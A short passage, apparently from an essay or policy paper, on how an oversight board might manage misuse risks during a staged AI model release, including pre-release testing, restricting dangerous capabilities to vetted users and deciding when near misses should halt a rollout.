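The board therefore has to deal with such harms before the first stage. Testers can try to get dangerous help from the model, and the developer can restrict its most dangerous abilities to vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. During the rollout, the board can halt the release after a single near miss, such as a blocked attempt to design a pathogen. But near misses differ in how close they come to disaster. If the board halted for every blocked request, it might never finish the rollout, and it has no record of past catastrophes to estimate how often near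 misses lead to one.
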